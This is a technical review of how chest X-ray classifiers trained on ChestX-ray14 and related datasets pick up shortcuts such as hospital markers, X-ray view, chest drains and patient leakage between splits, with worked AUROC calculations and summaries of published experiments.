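Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence is unusually high. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined more ordinary combinations, using ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Valencia, Spain. In the paper's versions of the data, the share of images labelled with pneumonia ranged from 1.3 per cent in ChestX-ray14 to 6.8 per cent in MIMIC-CXR. In a pool of those two datasets, ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.62 for pneumonia, by the formula above.

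Compton and colleagues trained one DenseNet-121 on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second, then tested both networks on images from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the finding at each hospital, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. This measure shows when a network does well overall but often misses, for example, pneumonia at one hospital.

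Adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for images that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the others, as expected if the network were using the hospital as a cue. Pneumonia was among the findings most harmed. The added data almost always helped with enlarged heart, although its prevalence also varied widely. Compton and colleagues suggest that the network relies less on the hospital for an enlarged heart because it is easy to see, whereas pneumonia is hard to see.

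Part of the loss in accuracy may occur because a network trained on additional images with few pneumonias tends to give every image a lower probability. With a fixed threshold, it can then miss more pneumonias even if it does not recognise the hospital. The AUROC would not show this loss and would not reliably show the shortcut either.

X-rays from the Guangzhou paediatric set differ even more visibly from those in ChestX-ray14. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) presents a training method meant to resist such shortcuts. Most of the pneumonia patients in its training data come from ChestX-ray14, and most of those in its test data come from Guangzhou. The average pneumonia X-rays from the two sources differ along the top edge. The Guangzhou patients are also young children, so chest size alone would often reveal the source.

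### COVID-19 classifiers with ChestX-ray14 as the negatives

Early in the pandemic, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers by taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negatives from another, often ChestX-ray14. The source then predicts the label perfectly, so sorting the images by source gives an AUROC of 1 by the formula above.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives were 408 X-rays from a public collection, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from ChestX-ray14. They trained a DenseNet-121, then tested it on images of other patients from the same sources and on X-rays from the Valencia region. They estimated that the network lost half of its predictive performance on the Valencia images.

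They then looked for other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks' performance fell as much, so the size of the model did not explain it. The positive images from Valencia came from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 but did not always show visible disease, which could have made that test harder. The team therefore counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

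Three further steps identified the markers as a cue:

- The team made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, the image edges, and arrows that authors had drawn on the published figures.
- They trained a pair of networks to turn a negative X-ray into a convincing positive one and back again, so that whatever these networks altered was a difference between the two groups. They changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. They also added, removed or altered side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.
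- They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the classifier's output before and after.

The third step gives the strongest evidence, because it changes the suspected cue and leaves the lungs unchanged. In the published example, the swap cut the classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image about a millionfold. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

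These figures come from individual images, so they show that the classifier used the markers but not how much of its overall score depended on them. DeGrave and colleagues add that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. For example, a classifier can recognise patients' position and sex at any hospital.

Cropping out the corners of an image does not guarantee that a network will stop using shortcuts. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using images that software had cropped to a box around the lungs. The COVID-19 images came from Hannover in Germany, and the other images came from ChestX-ray14 and had pneumonia as their only label. The network had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-back images from these two sources and 0.38 on images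 from other hospitals. A score that far below chance is hard to explain if the network had learned only signs of disease.

When images of both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUROC was 0.96 on test images from the same sources and 0.63 on images from other sources. Using a single region narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. The two Valencia collections still covered different hospitals and years.

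### Watermarks added on purpose

In real data, nobody knows how much of a score comes from a marker. To control this, Palepu and Beam (2022) printed their own symbols on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They gave each of five findings, none of them pneumonia, its own symbol, and added symbols to 90 per cent of the training images. Nine in ten of these images received the symbols of the findings they were positive for, and the rest received the symbols of the findings they were negative for.

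Palepu and Beam compared two ways of training the same CNN. The supervised network learned directly from the labels. The other used CLIP, in which an image network and a text network learn together to match each X-ray to its written report. Palepu and Beam expected CLIP to ignore the symbols, since no report mentions them. They then fine-tuned both networks on about 1 per cent of CheXpert, without symbols, and tested them on 234 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled.

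The table gives the average AUROC over the five findings. "Matching" means that every image positive for a finding carried that finding's symbol, and "reversed" means that every image negative for the finding carried it.

| Network, trained with symbols | No symbols in test | Matching symbols | Reversed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
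| Supervised, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Before fine-tuning, the supervised network scored as well on clean images as an identical network trained without symbols (0.866). It had learned to recognise the diseases but ignored them whenever a symbol was present. A test on clean images would not have revealed the problem, and a test with matching symbols would have made the network look perfect.

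Fine-tuning on clean images hardly changed this behaviour, probably because those images never penalised the network for relying on the symbols. CLIP did better after fine-tuning, scoring 0.648 on reversed symbols, but it still scored 0.25 higher on matching symbols, so it also relied on them. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols predicted the label more strongly than real markers usually do. They see this as a way to make the effect visible, but the size of the drop should not be applied to ordinary X-rays.

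### Markers within ChestX-ray14 alone

Every image in ChestX-ray14 comes from the same hospital, so the hospital of origin predicts the label with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and cannot raise the reported accuracy of a classifier trained and tested only on this dataset. A similar shortcut within the hospital would require a visible difference between images that is correlated with the pneumonia label. Images from different wards or machines could differ in this way.

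Such differences can be easy to detect and still help little in predicting the label, as at Mount Sinai. A network there correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had distinctive text and were stored with black and white reversed. The pneumonia label was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). But only 7 per cent of these X-rays came from the emergency department, so by the formula above, sorting by department would give an AUROC of 0.51.

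A similar calculation is not possible for the NIH because the hospital has not reported how many of its images came from inpatients. But the dataset records the direction of the beam, and an anteroposterior (AP) view often means the patient is sicker.

Text on the image can reveal the view. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, networks trained to recognise the view from ordinary X-rays became significantly less accurate after software removed the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the text was present, so the anatomy also reveals the view.

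Experiments that cover part of the image give more direct evidence about pneumonia. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on PadChest images with the lungs blacked out. On other PadChest images prepared the same way, the networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. A radiology resident who examined a small sample of X-rays without lungs recognised only 2 of the 35 conditions present, so the networks were probably using something that doctors do not.

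On ChestX-ray14, the PadChest networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.55 for pneumonia, barely above chance. What they had learned from the rest of the Spanish images was of almost no use on the NIH images. Sourget and colleagues tested them on full images, which these networks had not seen in training, and that may explain some of the drop. The networks trained on full PadChest images also did poorly on ChestX-ray14, scoring 0.62. None of the networks were trained on ChestX-ray14, so the result does not rule out cues specific to the NIH images.

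Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, did the reverse within ChestX-ray14. They kept the lungs and blacked out the rest, which removes most markers and borders, and trained new networks on the result. They used 10,486 images, including all 1,431 with the pneumonia label. A tight mask kept a narrow margin around the lungs and a loose mask kept a wider one. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia, averaged over five random splits:

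| Network | Full image | Loose mask | Tight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.682 |

The loose mask lowered the pneumonia score by at most 0.008, which is within the variation between splits, and the tight mask lowered it by about 0.02. If markers in the corners were responsible for much of the score, removing them should have lowered it more. Some of the drop with the tight mask may be unrelated to shortcuts, because that mask can remove parts of the lung next to the heart where pneumonia also appears.

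Miao and colleagues split the data by image instead of by patient, so patient leakage may have raised all the scores. A network trained on masked images can also use another cue inside the lungs in place of a missing marker, such as the effect of the beam's direction on the shape of the chest. The results therefore suggest that the area outside the lungs adds little information beyond what the lungs provide, but they do not show how much an ordinary network relies on markers when they are visible.

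An activation map that highlights the lungs is not evidence that the network has found the disease. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and measured how concentrated its maps were on the chest, where 1 means that the highlighting is spread evenly over the image. For the findings the network flagged, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67, and fewer than 3 per cent of the maps fell below 1, so the highlighting was evidently not mainly in the corners. But at the NIH, the maps of wrong answers were as concentrated on the chest as those of right ones.

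## Do patient position, X-ray view and medical devices stand in for disease?

A patient who is too ill to stand usually has an X-ray in bed, taken from the front (the AP view), with tubes and wires lying across the chest. The AP view and the devices tend to accompany serious disease, so a classifier can use them to predict a label without finding disease in the lungs. The clearest measurement of this in ChestX-ray14 is for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, where a classifier did much better on patients who already had a chest drain. The evidence for pneumonia is less direct and points to a smaller effect.

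### How illness changes the picture

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) describes two ways pneumonia can affect an X-ray. The infection makes part of the lung denser, which shows as a shadow. Its symptoms also influence which department treats the patient, and departments use different machines and views. A classifier can learn from both effects, but the link between pneumonia and the view depends on a hospital's routines and may differ elsewhere.

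The view changes the whole image. In an AP view, the heart is further from the detector and looks larger, and the shoulder blades cover more of the lungs. Portable machines may also print "PORTABLE" or "SEMI-UPRIGHT" on the image. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to tell AP from PA images in Stanford's CheXpert dataset, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out images. The pixels that most influenced its predictions were spread over the entire image, including the lungs.

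Medical devices can also act as clues to disease. Rafferty and Rajan list breathing tubes, chest drains and ventilator equipment as indirect signs of severe illness in datasets with many intensive-care patients. In X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest, Sourget and colleagues found that a network's score for an enlarged heart drew on both the heart and the patient's pacemaker, a device that is common in people with heart disease but does not enlarge the heart.

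### How well the view predicts pneumonia

*Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2018) reports 67,310 PA images and 44,810 AP images in ChestX-ray14, which makes 40 per cent of the images AP. Published figures for how common pneumonia is in each view are hard to find, but anyone can work them out from the label file. The table applies the formula for a yes-or-no cue, from the discussion of hospital markers above, to three possible pneumonia counts.

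| Share of the 1,431 pneumonia images that are AP (assumed) | Prevalence in AP images | Prevalence in PA images | AUROC of the view alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.70 |

Baltruschat and colleagues trained a small network on the patient's age, sex and view, without the image. Its AUROC averaged 0.61 over 15 labels (the 14 findings and "No Finding"), though scores for individual findings may differ widely. In PadChest, Sourget and colleagues used birth year, sex and view in the same way and reached AUROCs of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for fluid around the lung, 0.71 for collapsed lung tissue and 0.70 for pneumothorax, but 0.60 for pneumonia.

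Pneumonia can also be less common in AP images than in PA images. In CheXpert, Janizek and colleagues found it in 2.1 per cent of AP images and 3.9 per cent of PA images, although AP patients are usually sicker. Together with an overall prevalence of about 2.4 per cent, those figures imply that roughly five in six images are AP and that the view alone has an AUROC of about 0.55. A classifier that learned from CheXpert to lower its pneumonia score for AP images would do worse at a hospital where bedridden patients have more pneumonia.

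The best available test within a single view averages over all findings and does not report pneumonia separately. *CLARiTy* (2025) trains a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14 and scores it on the official test images. The model's average AUROC was 0.825 on the full test set, 0.822 on PA images only and 0.803 on AP images only. Comparing patients within one view removes the view as a clue, so if the network had gained a lot from it, both single-view scores should have been well below 0.825. The view therefore seems to add little on average, though it could add more for pneumonia or any other single finding.

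In the official split, 14,499 of the test images (57 per cent) are AP, compared with about 35 per cent of the training and validation images. Images of bedridden patients therefore make up a much larger share of the test set than of the training data.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues looked for patterns in a network's mistakes on ChestX-ray14. They trained a simple second classifier to separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong, then examined the images this classifier singled out. For effusion (fluid around the lung), these tended to be blurrier and darker, and most were AP. AP images made up 38 per cent of the images without the effusion label but 55 per cent of the network's errors on them. The network was wrong on 12.6 per cent of the images without the label, so its false-alarm rate was about 18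 per cent in AP images and 9 per cent in PA images.

Some of the false alarms may be real effusions without a label, because radiologists often leave known findings out of their reports, probably more often for bedridden patients who have frequent X-rays. The pattern was similar for infiltration, the label closest to pneumonia. AP images were easier to classify when the patient had the finding and, to a lesser extent, harder when the patient did not. For masses, AP images were harder to classify when the patient had one. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues do not report results for pneumonia.

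### Training a pneumonia classifier to ignore the view

Janizek and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier's scores depended on the X-ray view. They trained a DenseNet-121, the type of network used in CheXNet, on CheXpert and gave a second, much smaller network only its pneumonia score. The smaller network could predict the view well above chance, so the classifier was evidently giving AP and PA images different scores. The smaller network could not predict the patient's sex, as one would expect, since pneumonia was equally common in men and women (2.4 per cent).

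They then trained the two networks against each other. The small network kept trying to guess the view from the pneumonia score, while the classifier learned to predict pneumonia and make those guesses fail:

classifier's loss = error in predicting pneumonia − error of the small network in guessing the view

By the end, the small network did no better than chance. The team compared this method with three simpler ones and tested all the classifiers on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset. The same software labelled both datasets, so labelling rules could not explain the differences. Each figure is the average AUROC for pneumonia over three training runs.

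| Method | CheXpert (internal test) | MIMIC-CXR (external test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Training against the view-guessing network | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Giving the network the view as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting AP images until pneumonia was equally common in both views | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Drawing training images at rates that cancel the link | 0.685 | 0.648 |

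When the classifier ignored the view, its score fell by 0.044 at Stanford and rose by 0.036 in Boston. This is the most direct evidence that a pneumonia classifier's internal score can depend partly on the view, but it is modest evidence, because the Stanford test had only 100 images with pneumonia and scores from ordinary training varied by 0.016 (one standard deviation) from run to run. Deleting images gave lower scores than ordinary training at both hospitals, probably because it removed 77,117 images, about a third of the data.

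The result comes from CheXpert, where pneumonia was more common in PA images, so the size of the effect does not apply to ChestX-ray14. The method would also work on ChestX-ray14, since the NIH recorded the view for every image.

### Chest drains and collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Later X-rays can show both the drain and the remaining air until the lung has fully expanded. Baltruschat and colleagues show a ChestX-ray14 image labelled pneumothorax in which the patient already has a drain.

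In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the false alarms and missed cases from Zech's public copy of CheXNet and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax image in the test set.

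| Pneumothorax images | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The classifier did worst on pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. These patients most needed the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment. The team found a drain in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax images, so the overall score of 0.87 hid the poorer performance on patients without one.

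The 80 per cent share of pneumothorax images with a drain does not fit the other figures. If the images with and without drains had the same negatives, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by their shares. A share of 80 per cent would give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91, whereas the overall AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to a share of about 59 per cent. A later hand count, in a set of labels called NEATX, found drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the official test set, or 63 per cent. Either fewer than 80 per cent of the pneumothorax images used to calculate the AUROC had a drain, or the two groups had different negatives. In either case, the drop from 0.94 with a drain to 0.77 without one is large.

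The drain may not account for the entire drop in AUROC. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels of drained patients to be more accurate, since a radiologist is unlikely to be wrong about a pneumothorax that a colleague has already treated. If more of the positive images without drains were mislabelled, AUROC on those images would be lower even for a network that ignored drains. Patients who needed a drain may also have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

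*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with networks trained only on CheXpert. Two data science students marked the drains in CheXpert, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the drain labels for ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The team varied the number of training images and repeated each training run three times.

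| Training images | Tested on | With a drain | Without a drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 24,000 | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 24,000 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Training on six times as much data raised the scores but barely narrowed the gap. The gap was about twice as large at the NIH, whose X-rays were not used in training, as at Stanford. Side markers differ between hospitals, but drains look much the same everywhere, so a classifier that relies on drains can keep doing so at a new hospital. An external test will not reveal this unless researchers score patients with and without drains separately.

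### A smaller gap in 2026, and why the gaps differ

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, tested MedCLIP, a network already trained on X-rays and medical text. They left the network unchanged and trained 17 linear probes (simple classifiers) on the output of its successive layers, using the pneumothorax labels in ChestX-ray14. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.839 on the official test set, 0.840 among images with a drain and 0.812 among those without, a gap of only 0.03.

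The three studies made different comparisons, so their results do not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains than the earlier networks did. Pedersen and colleagues compared pneumothorax images that had a drain only against other images that had one, so the drain could not help the network rank them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared pneumothorax images with and without drains against drain-free negatives, a comparison in which detecting the drain raises a network's score the most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues apparently used all the negatives.

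The comparison by Pedersen and colleagues omits two kinds of pair: a pneumothorax with a drain against a negative without one, and a pneumothorax without a drain against a negative with one. The overall AUROC of 0.839 limits the possible scores on these pairs but does not determine them. The paper's counts are enough to show how much this matters. A network that ignored drains might score 0.85 on both kinds, while one that relied on drains might score 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second. Both hypothetical cases reproduce all three published scores.

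| Negatives used in the comparison | Network that ignores drains: with / without | Network that relies on drains: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Same drain status as the positives (Pedersen and colleagues) | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| All negatives (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.76 |
| Negatives without a drain (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.81 |

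A network that relies on drains could therefore have a gap of 0.12 in the 2019 comparison and 0.03 in the one by Pedersen and colleagues. Their result does not rule out the shortcut in the newer network, and they see signs of it in the layers. The probes' average confidence (the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5) was similar for all groups up to the 13th of 16 blocks of layers and differed between groups after that. Boland and colleagues had seen late jumps of this kind when they planted a small visible object in training images. However, the measure does not distinguish probabilities above 0.5 from those below it, so it cannot show whether a drain pushed the score towards pneumothorax.

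The drain labels may also be unreliable. Non-experts marked drains by hand in the pneumothorax images, but a network labelled all the others. Pedersen and colleagues found small drains that the network had missed in three of five images, but they had picked striking cases, so this is not an error rate. The network may also have reported drains that were not there. It labelled drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax (46 per cent), which seems high even for a hospital with many seriously ill patients.

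The hand-made NEATX labels cover only pneumothorax images, so a detector trained on them is trained on no images of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), also trained on NEATX, was right on 97.1 per cent of held-out images. That figure does not measure accuracy on images without pneumothorax, where the errors in the MedCLIP study occurred.

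The last probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Among images it gave a high probability of pneumothorax, fewer had the label than the probability implied. The gap was slightly smaller for images with a drain. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure this error.

Pneumothorax classifiers do not always perform much worse on images without chest tubes. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports a model that did about as well on these images as on the whole test set, using labels that Google's radiologists had agreed on. Because the radiologists looked for the collapsed lung in the image, their labels should contain fewer errors among cases without tubes, which would narrow the performance gap even if the model had not changed.

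### What drains imply for pneumonia

Pneumonia has no equivalent of the chest drain used for pneumothorax. The usual treatment is antibiotics, which don't show on an X-ray. Some patients with severe pneumonia need a breathing tube, but most pneumonia patients never do, and the tube is also used for heart failure, serious injuries and recent surgery. If 15 per cent of pneumonia images and 5 per cent of the others showed a breathing tube (both figures are invented), classifying images by the tube alone would give an AUROC of 0.55. Chest drains appear in 63 per cent of pneumothorax images. Assuming they appear in 10 per cent of the others, classifying by the drain alone would give an AUROC of 0.77.

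A network could combine several weak cues, such as the AP view, a breathing tube, monitoring wires and a feeding tube, into an estimate of how ill the patient is, and seriously ill patients have pneumonia more often. Some of these devices also raise the risk of pneumonia; a breathing tube, for example, gives bacteria a path into the lungs. But the estimate would not separate pneumonia from the other conditions that put people in intensive care, and many of the pneumonia-negative images in ChestX-ray14 show patients with those conditions.

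The drain experiment is a useful warning that an average can hide poor performance on some patients. A pneumonia classifier might do well on bedridden patients with several devices and badly on someone who walks into a clinic with a cough, and a single AUROC would not show the difference. Checking for this requires device labels for images with and without pneumonia. Pneumonia images with and without devices can then each be compared with pneumonia-free images with and without devices, as in the drain example. NEATX does not have the necessary labels because it covers only drains and only pneumothorax images.

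### Classifying X-rays with the lungs hidden

Sourget and colleagues trained networks on PadChest images with the lungs blacked out, and the networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Birth year, sex and view cannot fully explain that score, so the networks must have used something else in the images.

The team also tested networks trained on whole images, changing only the test images. For all five findings, including pneumonia, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. With a mask cut tightly around the lungs, the lungs-only score for pneumonia was close to chance or below it. Scores came near those for whole images only after the team widened the visible area well beyond the lungs. When they instead enlarged the blacked-out area, the pneumonia score stayed above chance until none of the image was left.

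These swaps are hard to interpret because a network trained only on whole X-rays may react unpredictably to large black shapes with sharp edges. The networks trained on masked images avoid that problem, so their score is stronger evidence.

These results are compatible with those of Miao and colleagues, whose networks lost little accuracy on ChestX-ray14 when given only the lungs. Illness and the X-ray view affect the whole image, so a network can get much the same information from the lungs or from the rest of the image when the other is hidden.

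A good objection to the lung-hiding experiments is that they leave some of the lung visible, because lung masks usually omit the parts behind the heart and below the top of the diaphragm. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) compared standard masks with CT scans and found that the masks missed 27 per cent of the lungs, and 33 per cent of the left lung. A shadow behind the heart would therefore remain visible in an image whose lungs were supposedly hidden.

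That explains less about the 0.74, because the networks with that score were trained on images with a black rectangle over both lungs, which also covered most of the heart. The radiology resident in the same study recognised two conditions without seeing the lungs, both in images with the tighter mask, and one of them was an enlarged heart.

Direct signs of disease are rarely far from the lungs and heart. Chapagai and colleagues drew a region around both and compared it with 188 boxes that a radiologist had drawn around signs of disease on NIH images. On average, 96.3 per cent of a box lay inside the region, and most of the rest was over the chest wall. Outside the region, a network has to rely on indirect evidence such as the body's outline, arm position and devices.

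Indirect evidence can be medically sound. A very thin patient may have a chronic illness that makes infection more likely. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce the report of a lymphoma patient who had a port under the skin, a device often used to give chemotherapy, which weakens the immune system. A doctor would take that into account, and a network could legitimately do the same.

If a classifier raises its pneumonia score because the patient is thin, bedridden and has a port, its AUROC improves, but the doctor already knows these things. A fair test compares the classifier with a prediction made from the facts available at the bedside. Sourget and colleagues used only three of the many such facts.

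Sound medical evidence should remain at least partly useful at another hospital. Yet the PadChest networks trained on images without the lungs scored barely above chance for pneumonia on ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on just the rectangle containing the lungs scored 0.59, close to the 0.62 of those trained on whole images. The networks trained without lungs may have scored lower because they had not been trained on whole images, but they should still have done better if they had learned to recognise frail patients.

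## How do images of the same patient end up in both training and test data?

Patient leakage can happen when a researcher splits the data by image rather than by patient. Most of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 belong to patients who had several X-rays, so if a program shuffles the images and puts 80 per cent in training and 20 per cent in test, many patients will have images in both. The label file gives a patient number for each image, so researchers can avoid the problem by shuffling patients instead. Several early papers did not do this, and some later ones have put the same patients in both sets by combining ChestX-ray14 with datasets built from it.

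### How many test images a random split affects

Oakden-Rayner counted how many X-rays each patient had. The bands in this table follow from those counts.

| X-rays per patient | Patients | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,503 | 17,503 | 16% |
| 2 to 5 | 8,481 | 24,536 | 22% |
| 6 to 10 | 2,596 | 19,613 | 17% |
| 11 to 50 | 2,074 | 39,656 | 35% |
| More than 50 | 151 | 10,812 | 10% |

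The 43 per cent of patients who have more than one X-ray account for 84 per cent of the images, and the 16 per cent who have more than five account for 63 per cent. Eighteen patients have more than 100 X-rays each.

Now take a test image whose patient has k images in total. In a random 80/20 split, each of the patient's other k − 1 images has a 0.2 chance of landing in the test data too. The chance that all of them do is 0.2 multiplied by itself k − 1 times, which gives:

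P(at least one other image of the patient is in training) = 1 − 0.2^(k−1)

If images are split at random into 80 per cent training and 20 per cent test data, the probability that the patient in a test image also appears in the training data is 80 per cent for a patient with two images, 96 per cent for three and 99.97 per cent for six. Leakage is therefore almost certain for test images from patients with more than five X-rays, who account for 70,081 images, and at least 80 per cent likely for those from patients with two to five, who account for 24,536. Overall, at least 80 per cent of test images show a patient who also appears in the training data. Patients with two to five X-rays have 2.9 on average, which narrows the figure to between 82 and 83 per cent. With the common split of 70 per cent training, 10 per cent validation and 20 per cent test, the minimum is 78 per cent.

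### What a network gains from having seen the patient

Many of the long series probably come from intensive care, where patients often have an X-ray every day. Oakden-Rayner notes that such images change very little from one to the next, so a test image often has a near-copy in the training data.

A neural network can also recognize the same patient in images taken years apart. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to decide whether two ChestX-ray14 images show the same person. It passes both images through identical copies of one CNN and compares the results. The team tested the network only on patients whose images were not in the training data.

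The network had an AUROC of 0.994 and an accuracy of 95.6 per cent on 100,000 test pairs, in half of which both images came from the same patient. A version trained slightly differently recognised 97 per cent of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86 per cent of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases and changes between AP and PA views made almost no difference.

The team also trained a network to search the 25,596 test images for the closest match to a given X-ray. At full size, the closest match came from the same patient 99.6 per cent of the time. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size the CheXNet team used, the figure was still 97.6 per cent. Shrinking the images therefore removes some signs of disease but keeps most of the information that identifies the patient.

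Maps of the network's attention highlighted the ribs, the collarbones and the outline of the lungs. The network did just as well on a small set of images without objects such as surgical clips, so these were not essential. Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that noise left by the hospital's anonymisation may have helped. The network cannot have relied mainly on this noise, since it reached an AUROC of 0.987 on Stanford's CheXpert without further training.

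This network was trained only to recognise patients, so the experiment shows that the images contain identifying information, but not that an ordinary pneumonia classifier uses it. A classifier gains from recognising a patient only if the patient's label tends to stay the same from one image to the next.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 per cent of the test images labelled pneumonia come from patients who also have a training image with that label, compared with 10 per cent of the other test images. By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a network that recognised those patients and used no other information would have an AUROC of 0.5 + ½ × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.65. Anyone with the label file can calculate the real percentages.

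Remembering a patient's earlier label is less likely to help a network with pneumonia than with a lasting condition such as an enlarged heart, because pneumonia usually clears within weeks. The label can also change while the disease persists, because the software finds no pneumonia in a follow-up report that consists only of "no change". A network that relied on the earlier label would then be penalized on the later image.

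### How CheXNet changed its split

The first version of *CheXNet*, dated 14 November 2017, describes two random splits of the data, 80/20 and 70/10/20 per cent. It does not mention keeping each patient's images in one set, and it calls the choice of split insignificant. The final version again uses a 70/10/20 split for the network that predicts all 14 findings, but divides the data by patient.

The AUROC for pneumonia rose slightly after the change to the split, from 0.763 to 0.768, whereas it should have fallen if leakage had inflated the first result. The score on the 420 images that radiologists had labelled also rose between versions, although the team also made changes other than the split.

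The 0.005 rise in CheXNet's score is weak evidence that leakage was harmless. Baltruschat and colleagues trained the same network on five random patient-disjoint splits, and its pneumonia score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.015. If CheXNet's scores varied as much, the difference between two single splits would have a standard deviation of about 0.021. The observed rise would then be compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.05, so leakage could have added up to about 0.04 to the first score without showing up in this comparison.

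Other researchers continued to split by image. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) notes that Guan and colleagues reported better results than CheXNet using a random 70/10/20 split that did not keep each patient's images in the same set. *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks* (Gündel, Grbic and colleagues, 2018) objects to the same practice in the paper by Guan and colleagues and in one by Yao and colleagues.

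Splitting by image does not guarantee a high score. Miao and colleagues trained networks this way on 10,486 images, and they scored about 0.71 for pneumonia on full images. Baltruschat and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 0.744 when tested only on patients who were not in its training data. It also learned from many more images, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of leakage.

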